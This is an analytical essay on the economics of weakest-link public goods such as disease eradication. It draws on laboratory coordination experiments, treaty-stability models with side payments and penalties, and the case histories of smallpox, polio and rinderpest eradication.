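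*Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) tests the remedy closest to a treaty. At the University of Innsbruck, 272 people played twenty rounds in 34 groups of eight. In the last ten rounds, half of the groups could form an "institution". Players first said whether they wanted to join. Those who did then learned how many others had joined and either confirmed or withdrew, and a single withdrawal dissolved the institution. If everyone confirmed, each member proposed a number, and the computer then played the lowest proposal for all members.

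If all eight players are members, proposing 7 is safe, because if someone else proposes 3, everyone provides 3 and pays for only 3. Unanimity removes the risk of paying for effort that others waste by providing less, though it often makes international bodies slow.

With Van Huyck's payoffs, the lowest number chosen in a group averaged 4.4 when the group could form an institution and 1.5 when it couldn't. Players tried to form one in all 90 possible cases and succeeded in 80. The whole group joined in 41 of those 80. These full institutions averaged 5.6, below the maximum of 7, and became rarer in later rounds.

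Caparrós and colleagues also ran a riskier game, in which anyone who chose a number above the lowest earned nothing. The averages were 3.5 with the option and 1.7 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant without one of the nine comparison groups, which had played 7 in every round. Players in this game almost never confirmed an institution unless everybody had joined.

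Quantal response equilibrium explains the collapse better than the recovery. Fitted to the last five rounds with van Huyck's payoffs, it gives an average choice of 1.7 without institutions, which matches what players chose. With institutions it gives 2.5, but players averaged 4.8, so they made better use of the institutions than the model predicts.

### From students to states

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their best argument is that most of the remedies for it make the experiment more like ordinary life, where people talk, watch each other and deal with the same partners repeatedly. Governments do all of this, and have been able to do it through the World Health Organization since 1948, so a game of silent, simultaneous choices is a poor model of how they decide on vaccination.

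But the survey's optimism is based on experiments with small groups. The repetitions of van Huyck's experiment that it lists had between 6 and 14 players, and no laboratory has tested whether a round of announcements would keep 195 players coordinated. Devetag and Ortmann also acknowledge that researchers in this field have hardly tried to match the payoffs in their experiments to real ones.

States may also fail to provide the level of protection they choose. A government that decides on 90 percent coverage may reach only 75 because of a war, a rumor about the vaccine or a shortage of nurses. Students always provided the number they chose, and the institution in Innsbruck carried out the agreed number automatically. A treaty can't do that, so the rise from 1.5 to 4.4 probably overstates what a similar agreement between states would achieve by itself.

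On the other hand, a state has less to lose from trusting the others. A student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns 10 cents instead of 70. A country that vaccinates 90 percent of its people against a disease it already faces keeps most of the benefit even if eradication fails. Doubt about other countries should therefore not reduce its coverage to the minimum. The doubt affects only the extra spending that is worthwhile if the disease will be eradicated everywhere, such as searching for the last few cases in a remote province. The experiments are a fair warning about that spending, because a government that expects one other country to fail has good reason to save its money.

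### When a few can tip the rest

Kunreuther and Heal's model of interdependent security, which they apply to airlines and computer networks, also has good and bad equilibria. A few parties who change their strategy can sometimes lead the rest to change theirs.

Suppose again that ten firms share a network and that each unprotected one has a 20 percent chance per year of letting in an intruder who harms them all. Each firm then loses 100, however many intruders get in. Protection costs 5 a year and stops intruders from entering through that firm. If k of the other firms are unprotected, protection is worth

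20 × 0.8ᵏ

to a firm, because it helps only when no intruder gets in through the others. When nobody else has protection, it is worth 2.7, so no firm wants to be the first to buy it. When everyone else has it, it is worth 20, so no firm wants to drop it.

Suppose three of the firms buy protection, perhaps because a regulator makes them. Each of the other seven then has six unprotected neighbors, so protection is worth 5.2 to it, just above the price of 5. They buy it too, and each purchase makes the next more attractive. Eventually every firm pays 5 a year to avoid an expected loss of 89. The regulator can then withdraw, because the first three firms now gain from staying protected. Kunreuther and Heal advise starting with the parties that put others at the greatest risk, because their failure to protect themselves most discourages others from buying protection.

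A strict weakest-link good does not tip so easily. In Van Huyck's game with eight players, if three were certain to choose a high number, each of the other five would still need each of the remaining four to be 84 percent reliable, down from 91 percent. In a world of 195 countries, if 150 were certain to do their part, each of the remaining 45 would still need each of the other 44 to be 98.4 percent reliable.

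Laboratory safety has the same structure as the network, but tipping is unlikely to matter much there as long as releases are rare. A 7 percent chance of a release elsewhere in the world in a given year lowers the value of a country's own precautions for that year by only about 7 percent, which will seldom change a government's decision. Vaccination doesn't tip in this way, because a country gains less from it once its neighbors are vaccinated.

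## When do defenders need payments or enforcement as well as agreement?

Agreement is enough for identical countries sharing a weakest-link good, because each would rather do its part once it is sure the others will do theirs. When countries want different levels of protection, the one that wants the least will provide more only if it is paid to or faces a penalty for refusing. Even identical countries can need payments or penalties to eradicate a disease, because the disease threatens a country less once its neighbors are rid of it.

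### Three unequal countries

In a simple example, three countries, Low, Middle and High, share a weakest-link defense. Providing a level q costs each country q²/2, and all three get Q, the lowest of their levels. Q is worth 2Q to Low, 6Q to Middle and 10Q to High, perhaps because an outbreak would do more damage to a richer economy. One more unit costs about q near any level q, so the stand-alone levels are 2, 6 and 10.

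As on Anarchia, the best equilibrium is the lowest stand-alone level, which here is 2. Low then receives 2 × 2 − 2²/2 = 2, Middle receives 10 and High receives 18, for a total of 30. For the group, another unit of protection adds 18 in benefits and 3q in costs, so the best level is 6, which gives a total of 54.

Raising the common defense level from 2 to 6 lowers Low's payoff from 2 to −6, so Low needs a transfer of at least 8 to agree. Middle gains 8 and High gains 24, so they could pay Low 8 out of their joint gain of 32 and still have 24 left.

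An unconditional gift of 8 from High would not work in this example, because Low would stay at level 2 and end up with 10. The payment has to depend on what Low provides, but then one side has to act first. If High pays in advance, Low can keep the money without providing more, and if Low provides level 6 in advance, High can refuse to pay. Yearly payments for yearly effort limit the loss to one year, but they do not help much with a single large expense such as building a laboratory.

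High could instead pay two thirds of whatever Low spends. Low's own cost then falls to q²/6, the level it would choose on its own rises to 6, and it has no reason to choose a lower level as long as the subsidy lasts. The subsidy costs High 12 rather than 8, which is still half of what High gains. High also has to be able to verify what Low spends.

### Who stays in a treaty

*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) models such bargains as a two-stage game. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. Members then choose the contribution level that maximizes their combined welfare, each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself, and everyone gets the lowest level chosen. The treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

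Without transfers, no treaty that would raise the level above 2 is stable. Such a treaty has to include Low, because as an outsider Low would stay at 2 and keep everyone at that level. But as a member, Low gets a payoff below the 2 it could get by leaving. Caparrós and Finus prove that the same result holds whenever stand-alone levels differ, whatever the exact costs and benefits.

With transfers, the treaty has to leave each member at least as well off as it would be if it alone left.

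| Country | No treaty (level 2) | Full treaty (level 6), before transfers | If it alone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| Middle | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| High | 18 | 42 | 32 |
| Total | 30 | 54 | 52 |

With equal cost curves, a treaty's preferred level is the average of its members' stand-alone levels. If Middle leaves, Low and High still prefer 6, so Middle loses nothing by leaving. If High leaves, Low and Middle choose 4, and High receives 32 without paying anyone. The full treaty produces 54, and keeping every member in takes 52, so the treaty is stable with 2 to spare.

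Middle will contribute nothing, although it is 8 better off than with no treaty. High will pay up to 10, and Low will accept 8 or more. A treaty between Low and High alone would also reach 6, and Middle would match that level from outside it. This smaller treaty has a surplus of 16, because it would end if High left, so High could not leave and still benefit from it.

All this assumes that the remaining members carry on after someone leaves. If one departure dissolved the treaty, each country would compare its share of 54 with its share of 30, and suitable transfers could always keep every country in. The institutions in the Innsbruck experiment did dissolve if a single player withdrew before they took effect. A threat to dissolve the treaty is harder to believe between states, because once Middle had left, Low and High would lose 16 if they stopped cooperating.

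### Which mix of countries holds together

If the average stand-alone level stays at 6, a full treaty produces 54 whatever the mix, but it is not stable for every mix.

| Stand-alone levels | Level with no treaty | Gain from a full treaty | Left over after matching what each could get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| 2, 8, 8 | 2 | 24 | −3 |

Caparrós and Finus find that a full treaty is easiest to sustain when the distribution of countries is positively skewed, with most slightly below the average and one far above it. The one very keen country knows that nobody else will pay if it leaves. In the last row, by contrast, each of the two keen countries can leave and rely on the other to bring Low up to 5. Each will therefore pay at most 2.5 to keep the full treaty going, and together these payments fall short of the 8 that Low needs.

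The mix that makes a treaty stable also tends to make it less valuable. With levels of 4, 4 and 10, the treaty is stable but adds only 6, because the countries were already at 4 without it. The economists call this the paradox of cooperation, a phrase Barrett coined for treaties on summation goods.

If the full treaty fails when the levels are 2, 8 and 8, Low and one of the keen countries can still form a stable treaty at level 5, which yields 52.5 in total. But each keen country has a reason to wait for the other to pay, because the outsider receives 27.5 while the payer keeps at most 23. Adding more countries at level 8 makes this worse. The stable treaty still has one payer and a level of 5 however many there are, while the best level for the group rises toward 8.

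A larger treaty can also be more stable than a smaller one. If a country with a stand-alone level of 20 joins three countries with levels of 2, 8 and 8, the full treaty becomes stable at level 9.5, with 12.5 to spare. This seldom happens with summation goods, where large treaties usually fail because outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without contributing.

In their COVID-19 paper, Caparrós and Finus argue that the world has the favorable mix, with a few rich countries that want strong controls and many poorer ones that would choose weaker controls. That may be right at the start of an eradication campaign. Near the end, when nearly every country is free of the disease and one or two are not, the world looks more like 2, 8 and 8, with dozens of possible donors who could each leave the others to pay.

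Evidence on donors is mixed. *A game theoretic approach identifies conditions that foster vaccine-rich to vaccine-poor country* describes conditions under which each rich country does best by donating all its surplus doses if the other rich countries do the same. But smallpox eradication had trouble attracting money even though it was worth over 400 times its cost, according to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007).

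Agreements without payments can still be useful. The calculations above assume that countries reach at least level 2 without a treaty, but large groups in laboratory experiments often do worse. If the alternative were level 0, Low would accept any level up to 4 without a transfer, because its payoff, 2Q − Q²/2, is negative only above 4. A modest treaty could then hold without payments, though its level would be below 6.

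### Barrett's last country

Eradication adds a difficulty that the three-country example lacks, because countries' incentives change as they approach the goal.

Barrett supposes that identical countries each choose a coverage p, at a cost of c for every person vaccinated. As long as the disease survives in some other country, a country's payoff per head is

−bR0(1 − p)[α(1 − p) + (1 − α)(1 − p̄)] − cp

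p̄ is the average coverage in the other countries, and b is the cost of an infection, scaled so that the terms multiplying it give the share of people infected. The term in brackets is a weighted average of the unprotected shares at home and abroad. The weight α measures how closed the borders are. When α = 1, only coverage at home matters, and as α falls, more of the danger comes from abroad.

Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the part from abroad disappears. If p꜀ is the critical coverage, the last country's payoff is

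−αbR0(p꜀ − p)(1 − p) − cp

If the country reaches p꜀ as well, it pays cp꜀ once. The disease is then gone, and no country has any more infections or vaccination costs.

This game can have two symmetric equilibria. In the first, which Barrett calls control, each country vaccinates a share 1 − c/[bR0(1 + α)] of its people, or 67 percent in an example with R0 = 6, c = $10, b = $4 and α = 0.25. That is less than the 79 percent that would be best for the countries as a group if eradication were impossible, because each ignores the protection it gives its neighbors. In this equilibrium, infections and vaccinations together cost about $9.33 per person each year.

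In the second equilibrium, every country reaches the critical 83 percent and the disease disappears. The last country to act can eliminate the disease for a one-time cost of $8.33 per head or control it for about $5 per head every year, so it willingly chooses elimination. For a disease like this one, governments need only convince each other that they will all act.

If the disease is much milder, with b at $0.20 and everything else the same, countries left to themselves don't vaccinate, and infections cost $1.20 per head a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, losing that much every year forever is equivalent to losing $24 today. Eradication still costs $8.33, so its benefit to the world is nearly three times its cost.

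But suppose all countries except one have eliminated the disease. If the last one does nothing, its infections cost it αb(R0 − 1), or $0.25 per head a year. That has a present value of only $5, so the country will not spend $8.33 to eliminate the disease. Its neighbors' herd immunity already protects it from most of the danger. If its losses had stayed at $1.20 a year, it would have eliminated the disease without any prompting.

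This reasoning underlies Barrett's Proposition 5, which states that coordination will not always be enough to achieve full cooperation. One country's refusal to cooperate also undoes the others' progress, because in this model identical countries would rather let the disease back in than keep paying to stay free of it. The model has no equilibrium in which only some countries are free of the disease.

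A payment of $3.33 per head would change the last country's decision, as would a penalty of the same size. If there were 100 countries of equal size, the other 99 could fund the payment for about 3.4 cents per head. That is a small amount, but because the countries are identical, any of them could hold out to be the one that gets paid, and if they all do, nobody is left to pay.

### How often would the last country refuse?

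The example depends heavily on open borders. With α at 0.25, three quarters of the risk to an unvaccinated person comes from abroad when the disease is circulating everywhere. That might be true in a border town, but in a large country most people catch diseases from people in the same country. In this example, the last country would eliminate the disease on its own if α were above about 0.42, so imported herd immunity by itself is a fairly weak reason for a large country to hold out.

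Inequality can produce the same refusal even when the borders are closed to the disease, so that α is 1. Suppose vaccination costs $30 per person in the last country because many of its people live in remote places. Elimination then costs $25 per head and saves $20, so the country refuses, although the rest of the world would gladly cover the missing $5. A government may also have more urgent uses for its money and staff. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where famine was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox in circulation.

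In Barrett's model, a higher R0 strengthens a country's incentive to eliminate a disease. Public health writers usually treat a low R0 as an advantage because it lowers the critical coverage, but a high R0 also raises the harm from leaving the disease alone, and in the model the second effect is larger. If R0 were 12 instead of 6 in the mild example with open borders, elimination would cost the last country $9.17 per head and save it $11, so it would go ahead.

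That result relies on every vaccination costing the same. In practice, the last people to reach are usually the most expensive to vaccinate, which favors diseases with a low critical coverage. The model is also static, and Barrett acknowledges one special case, worked out by another economist, in which the benefit that vaccinated people give others disappears once the analysis follows the disease over time.

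Countries may also save less after eradication than the model assumes. When they stop vaccinating they become vulnerable again, and *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* warns that the risk of the disease returning may be great. A country that expects to keep vaccinating as a precaution gains less from eradication and will want a larger payment to take part.

*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, distinguishes four cases. Eradication may not be worth its cost to the world, or it may be so valuable to each country that every country eliminates the disease without prompting. Between these extremes, countries may be willing to act only if the others do, or the last country may be unwilling even if all the others do. The review considers these two middle cases the most likely. A campaign's organizers need to find out early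 which one they face, because assurances that other countries will act can work in the first case but won't persuade the last country in the second.

### Penalties instead of payments

Countries can also threaten to penalize those who stay out of a treaty. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) simulates 15 identical countries that face a disease with an R0 of 5 and must vaccinate indefinitely. Treaty members choose the coverage that minimizes their combined costs from vaccination and illness. Without penalties, only three countries stay in, because members export fewer infections as the treaty grows, which makes staying out more attractive.

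Suppose members can also restrict travel to and from outsiders. Restrictions cost both sides money, so a group imposes them only if it has at least 10 members when they are expensive, or at least 6 when they are cheap. The treaty of all 15 then becomes stable, because the threat of restrictions is enough to keep members from leaving and no border ever has to close.

A threat to close borders is believable because the restrictions also keep infections out of the countries that impose them. A threat to dissolve a treaty is less believable because it would hurt the remaining members as well as the deserter. But Klepac and colleagues cite an estimate that extensive border restrictions would cost the United States 0.8 percent of its national income, or more than $130 billion at 2013 values. Penalties also work poorly against a country that wants to eliminate a disease but can't, since isolation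 makes it poorer without getting more children vaccinated.

A second simulation has eight countries, and the cost of an infection ranges from 1 to 15 units depending on the country. When each acts alone, the country with the lowest cost vaccinates nobody, while the one with the highest cost vaccinates more than the critical 80 percent and still has cases because infected people keep arriving. Full cooperation raises coverage in the lowest-cost country from zero to more than 30 percent. The two countries with the lowest costs are worse off under cooperation, but the others save enough to compensate them. So payments matter even when the goal is only to control a disease and no strict minimum applies.

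### What a mediator can add

Arce and Sandler look for institutions that need neither payments nor penalties. They apply Robert Aumann's idea of a correlated strategy, in which countries base their separate choices on a shared signal, to weaker-link goods. In their main example, two identical countries each provide 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The table shows what each country receives after costs, with the row country first.

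| Row country provides | Column country provides 0 | Provides 1 | Provides 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Both countries do well if each provides 2 units, but either can then gain by dropping to 1. If neither country randomizes, the only equilibria have one country providing 1 unit and the other providing nothing, and neither wants to be the provider.

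Suppose a mediator picks one of three plans at random. In the first, the row country provides 1 and the column country 2; in the second, they swap; in the third, both provide 2. The mediator tells each country only its own number. A country told to provide 1 knows the other has been told to provide 2, and 1 is its best reply. A country told to provide 2 does not know whether the other will provide 1 or 2. Its expected payoff is 3.25 if it obeys, and it cannot do better by disobeying. Each country's average payoff is 3.67, more than the 3 that even the free rider gets in equilibrium.

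This arrangement depends on secrecy, because a country told to provide 2 would quit if it knew that the other was providing only 1. Arce and Sandler liken this secrecy to the "veil of uncertainty" in treaties whose members cannot foresee how the rules will affect them. For instance, governments might agree that the countries nearest to a future conflict will send most of the peacekeepers, before anyone knows where the conflict will be. Leadership can be described in the same way, with an international body or a powerful state that sends the signals and may keep part of the gain as its reward.

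The scheme is fragile, however. A country told to provide 2 has an expected payoff of 3.25 whether it provides 2, 1 or nothing, so even a small extra cost of obeying would give it a reason to disobey. It also has to trust that the mediator is choosing at random.

For a strict weakest-link good with unequal countries, signals achieve even less. Low will not go above 2 whatever it is told about what Middle and High will do, because each further unit costs it more than 2 and returns at most 2. A mediator can help the three countries reach level 2 when they might otherwise fall to 0, but getting them from 2 to 6 takes money or pressure.

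### What the models leave out

These models assume that the governments receiving payments can deliver whatever level they choose. If fighting prevented Low from exceeding level 3, no payment could raise it to 6, and donors would do better to negotiate access to the affected districts or send their own teams. Barrett's smallpox paper makes a similar distinction, since some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and needed help rather than persuasion.

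Domestic politics can limit payments in both donor and receiving countries. Donor governments have to justify spending abroad to voters who may never have seen the disease. In the receiving country, parents become less willing to vaccinate as cases grow rare, because the risk of side effects starts to look larger than the risk of infection. A payment to their government gives these parents no new reason to agree. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that people who refuse vaccination make up a growing share of those still unprotected.

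The required payment is uncertain when only the country receiving it knows how much it values protection. Low needs a payment of 8 to move from level 2 to level 6. If it pretends to value protection at only Q, rather than 2Q, it can claim to need 12.5. To keep up the pretense, it has to stay at level 1 for a while, losing only 0.5 a year. Arce and Sandler give this kind of misrepresentation as one reason for limiting most of their analysis to identical countries.

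Donors can avoid some of this bargaining by lowering costs directly, for example by providing trained staff or cheaper vaccines. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find that when countries know only their own costs, making lower costs more likely for even one country benefits them all.

The most serious omission from these models is deliberate attack. They all assume that every country gains from better protection and that no one spreads the pathogen on purpose. An attacker can look for the least protected population and release a pathogen there, which makes weak spots more dangerous than if outbreaks began only by chance. A government that saw a dangerous pathogen as a weapon might want its rivals to have less protection, and paying it to cooperate could cost more than the other countries would gain in total. Regular payments to the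 weakest defender could even tempt a hostile government to neglect its defenses deliberately, so donors facing such a government would have to rely on inspections and penalties, or spend the money on their own protection.

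## What did smallpox eradication need, and why has polio not followed?

Smallpox eradication needed vaccine, money and trained staff from abroad, because many countries that still had the disease wanted to get rid of it but couldn't do so alone. It also depended on the virus being easy to find. The polio campaign has had far more money and has cut cases by more than 99 percent since 1988. But most polio infections cause no symptoms, which makes the virus harder to find, and the main vaccine can itself cause outbreaks. In the last places with wild polio, the obstacle is often vaccine refusal or war, which foreign money does little to remove.

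### How the smallpox campaign worked

In 1967, when the WHO began its main campaign, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and territories with a combined population of more than a billion. It killed 1.5 to 2 million people that year (Barrett 2004, *Eradication versus control*). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The WHO's members adopted eradication as a shared goal in 1959, which gave each government reason to expect the others to act. For the first seven years, though, the effort had little money or staff, and smallpox remained common in much of Africa and South Asia. The countries that still had the disease were not waiting to see what others would do. India stood to gain about $150 million a year from eradication for an extra cost of about $17 million, and it had already tried to eliminate smallpox by itself. Barrett attributes India's failure, and that of many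 other poor countries, to a lack of technical and managerial expertise.

Other governments helped fill this gap. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives tropical heat, and the United States supported a campaign across twenty countries in West and Central Africa. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine for the WHO, because much of the vaccine used in endemic countries had been too weak to work. Like the payments in the treaty models, these gifts raised the contributions of the weakest countries.

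Ethiopia was closer to the reluctant last country in Barrett's theory, because famine was a more urgent problem there than a mild strain of smallpox. The WHO and foreign governments sent volunteers, vehicles and eventually helicopters, so Ethiopia had much less to pay for.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every endemic country. Late in 1966, a team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine tried something else. They searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreaks stopped although much of the population remained unvaccinated. If this kind of containment prevents a share d of the infections that would otherwise follow, then

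R = (1 − p)(1 − d)R0

If R0 is 5, vaccination alone has to reach 80 percent of the population to stop transmission. In a country with 50 percent coverage, each case leads to 2.5 others on average. If search teams prevent 70 percent of those, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

Containment made the weakest countries much easier to help. A poor health service may take decades to vaccinate 80 percent of the population, but searching for cases is a smaller job, and outsiders can organize much of it. Smallpox suited the method unusually well. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the illness, and the virus had no animal host.

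### Reinfection and certification

Smallpox could return from a neighboring country after a country had eliminated it. Botswana had to eliminate the disease twice, because it came back from South Africa and caused an epidemic of about a thousand cases in 1972. The WHO had little influence over South Africa, which had taken almost no part in its work since the other members suspended its vote over apartheid in 1964. But Botswana's own level of immunity was also too low to keep R below 1. Bangladesh was similarly reinfected when refugees returning from camps in India after the 1971 war brought smallpox back.

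Cross-border cooperation reduced this danger. Neighboring countries in West Africa ran their campaigns at about the same time, so none of them had to keep smallpox out for long while a neighbor was unprotected. Health workers who traced a case to another country also alerted that country, which could then try to contain the source.

Outside commissions then checked each country's claim to be free of the disease. Governments have reasons to hide outbreaks, since the news can hurt trade and tourism. Iran concealed smallpox in the early 1970s, and the virus spread through Iraq to Yugoslavia. It infected 175 people there in 1972, and the government vaccinated about 18 million. Certification also let governments save money by ending vaccination, which they could not safely do based only on their neighbors' word. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington,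 two years of surveillance and searching preceded the WHO's declaration of eradication in May 1980.

### A bargain that donors nearly passed up

The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979. International donors paid $98 million and the endemic countries paid $200 million, according to the Center's figures.

Barrett reports in *Global Disease Eradication* that WHO members approved the first smallpox eradication budget by only two votes, although it came to just $50,000 for each country that needed a program. The total was $2.4 million a year, which members had to pay through their regular dues. Voluntary cash gifts from all donors averaged less than $200,000 a year over the first seven years, less than a twelfth of that. Cash understates what donors gave, because much of their help came as vaccine, staff and direct aid between governments. Still, the contrast suggests that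 a small compulsory charge can be easier to collect than a voluntary gift, even when every donor would gain from giving.

Barrett's papers give very different estimates of the return on smallpox eradication. *Global Disease Eradication* puts the benefits at about 90 times the costs, *Eradication versus control* at about 450 times, and the later smallpox paper at more than 400. The figure of 450 is based on savings of $1.35 billion a year. At an interest rate of 3 percent, receiving that sum every year forever is worth $45 billion today, or 450 times the roughly $100 million of international funding.

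*Global Disease Eradication* does not show the calculation behind its figure of 90. But the same savings give exactly 90 if the costs include the endemic countries' $200 million and the interest rate is 5 percent, so these two choices probably explain the gap.

| Costs counted | Benefits per dollar at 3% interest | Benefits per dollar at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| International funding only, $100 million | 450 | 270 |
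| All spending, $300 million | 150 | 90 |

Counting only the international money assumes that the endemic countries would have spent their $200 million on controlling smallpox anyway, while counting their money too assumes that they would have spent nothing. The truth is somewhere in between, but smallpox eradication was an extraordinarily good investment by any of these ratios.

The United States alone could have justified paying for the whole international program. It saved about $150 million a year by no longer vaccinating, and Barrett values the total savings at around $5 billion, 50 times the program's cost. Yet the campaign was short of money until other countries, especially Sweden, gave more. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute and partly because it thought all the countries that benefited should help pay. Within each country,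 the gains were also divided among so many people that no group had much reason to lobby for them.

Doubts about whether eradication would work are a weaker explanation for the low contributions. At a benefit-cost ratio of 450, a donor who gave the campaign a one-in-ten chance of success would still have expected the world to get back 45 dollars for each dollar spent. Contributions also stayed low after the campaign had shown that it could succeed, and money was barely adequate in the final months.

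But donors did have in mind the recent failure of the campaign to eradicate malaria, which the WHO had launched in 1955. The campaign relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT and left out most of tropical Africa. Mosquitoes became resistant to the spray, and governments and donors lost interest as cases fell. Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases in 1963 but had about half a million by the end of the decade. In 1969, the WHO's members gave up on a deadline for eradication.

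Spraying had to continue for as long as malaria was a threat, so costs stayed high even when it succeeded. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* cites a 1961 estimate by WHO experts that maintaining the gains cost 65 to 75 percent as much per year as the initial attack. A smallpox vaccination, by contrast, protected a person for years, and the campaign could end once the virus was gone.

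Even with these advantages, smallpox eradication nearly failed. Barrett quotes its leaders as attributing many favorable decisions to "fortuitous and unpredictable political developments." This was true even when the disease remained only in the Horn of Africa.

### Why polio is harder to contain

The WHO's members launched the polio campaign in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but it has repeatedly missed its deadlines. *Challenges to global measles eradication* argues that the resulting cost overruns have discouraged donors from backing a measles campaign, much as the failure of the malaria campaign had weakened the case for eradicating smallpox.

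Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. If one infected person arrives in a town and new infections double with each round of transmission, the total passes 200 in the eighth round. By the time a doctor sees the first paralyzed child, the virus has usually spread well beyond that child's family and neighbors. Vaccinating the contacts of known cases, which worked well for smallpox, therefore comes too late. Laboratories can find the virus in sewage before it paralyzes anyone, but a positive sample identifies a neighborhood rather than an infected person.

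Polio campaigns have to rely on high coverage in every district instead, which takes repeated vaccination. Suppose each dose of oral vaccine protects one in five of the children who are still unprotected. If every child gets a dose in each round, it takes about eight rounds to reach the critical coverage of 83 percent. If each dose protects only one in ten, it takes about seventeen. After so many visits, families may well question why their children need another dose.

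In crowded parts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, in northern India, each dose protected far fewer children than it did elsewhere, and some experts doubted that India could ever stop the virus. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* describes these doubts, along with models showing that India could succeed if it vaccinated intensively enough. India stopped the virus with money and good management, as the smallpox campaign had done. It repeated its campaigns many times, adopted more effective versions of the vaccine, and had its last wild case in January 2011.

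### The boycott in northern Nigeria

In 2003, political and religious leaders in several northern Nigerian states halted polio vaccination. They said the vaccine contained substances that would make girls infertile or give children HIV. In Kano, the largest of these states, the boycott lasted almost a year. People there already had reason to distrust foreign medicine, because children had died in 1996 in a meningitis drug trial run by the American company Pfizer, and their families were suing.

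Nigeria had 202 wild polio cases in 2002, 355 in 2003 and 782 in 2004. The virus spread from there to about twenty countries that had been free of it, as far away as Yemen and Indonesia, which each had about 300 cases or more in 2005. Stopping these outbreaks is estimated to have cost around $500 million, nearly four times the $130 million shortfall that Barrett reports for the whole polio campaign in 2004 and 2005.

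The boycott was only partly to blame. Early in 2003 the polio campaign ran out of money for some of its work and had to cancel or postpone vaccination for the first time since 1999, which may have left some countries less protected when the virus reached them. The virus from Nigeria, the weak link, did the most damage in countries with only slightly stronger defenses. It did not cause epidemics in Europe or North America, where vaccination coverage was high enough to keep R below 1.

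During the boycott, Barrett suggested that polio eradication might depend on Kano. The WHO was publicly naming countries and provinces that fell behind in order to shame them, but criticism from abroad was unlikely to persuade leaders who already suspected a foreign plot. Kano needed help in the form of evidence from people its leaders trusted. It resumed vaccination in July 2004, after Nigerian officials and religious leaders had arranged their own tests of the vaccine and found a supplier in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country.

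### Inability, refusal and insecurity

A country may fail to vaccinate enough children because it lacks the means, because officials or parents refuse, or because fighting keeps vaccinators away. Northern India lacked the means, and more spending solved the problem. Nigeria later faced the other two obstacles as well. It recorded no wild cases for two years, then found in 2016 that the virus had been circulating undetected for years in Borno, a northeastern state where the armed group Boko Haram controlled large areas. Soldiers and local militias helped vaccinators reach some children, and others were vaccinated when their families fled. Africa was officially free of wild polio by 2020.

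In Pakistan, vaccine refusal and insecurity reinforce each other. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* describes hostility, boycotts and attacks that have killed polio workers and the police who guard them. Liam Donaldson, who chairs the campaign's independent monitoring board, blames part of this on a belief that eradication is something the West wants. The board has proposed making a committee of the region's health ministers responsible for stopping the virus in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Like the solution in Kano, this would change who asks people to accept the vaccine, but ministers may not be more popular than foreigners in districts that distrust their own government.

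Some Pakistani communities have also refused vaccination until officials provide electricity, roads or other services. This is the hold-out problem from Barrett's model at the scale of a village. Parents know how much officials want to reach every child, so they can bargain by refusing. Officials can meet these demands, and the services may be overdue anyway, but doing so may encourage other villages to make similar demands.

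Rinderpest, the only other disease to have been eradicated, presented fewer of these difficulties. It killed cattle, so herders could see for themselves why vaccination mattered. According to The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*, the United Nations began a coordinated campaign in 1994, aiming to end the spread of rinderpest by 2010, and later announced its success. Scientists had developed a version of the vaccine that needed little refrigeration, and campaigners trained herders to give it in parts of Sudan and Somalia where government vets could not go. Being certified free of rinderpest also made it easier for a country to sell livestock abroad, so the last countries had a reason of their own to finish.

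The New Republic treats the campaign as evidence that eradication probably needs global institutions. Rinderpest eradication is consistent with that view but is weak evidence for it, because the countries and herders had so much to gain themselves. Polio is a much harder test of those institutions in places where parents rarely see a paralyzed child and have heard rumors about the vaccine.

### The problem of stopping the vaccine

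The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. Vaccinated children shed this virus for several weeks, and other children who pick it up may become immune too. But where many children are unprotected, the vaccine virus can keep spreading for a year or more and mutate into a form that causes paralysis, called circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. The injected, inactivated vaccine contains no live virus, so it cannot start an outbreak. However, it costs more and is much less effective at preventing infection in the gut, so it protects a child from paralysis but does little to stop the virus from spreading in places with poor sanitation.

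To eradicate polio completely, the world therefore has to stop using the oral vaccine, and countries have to stop at nearly the same time. Suppose a country stops when 10 percent of its people have no immunity, and births add unprotected children equal to 3.5 percent of the population each year. With an R0 of 6, an outbreak can grow once more than a sixth of the population is unprotected, a level the country reaches in a little under two years. If a neighbor is still using the live vaccine by then, its vaccine virus can cross the border and spread. The most dangerous neighbor during the eradication campaign is the one that vaccinates least, but after a country stops using the oral vaccine, it may be the one that keeps using it longest.

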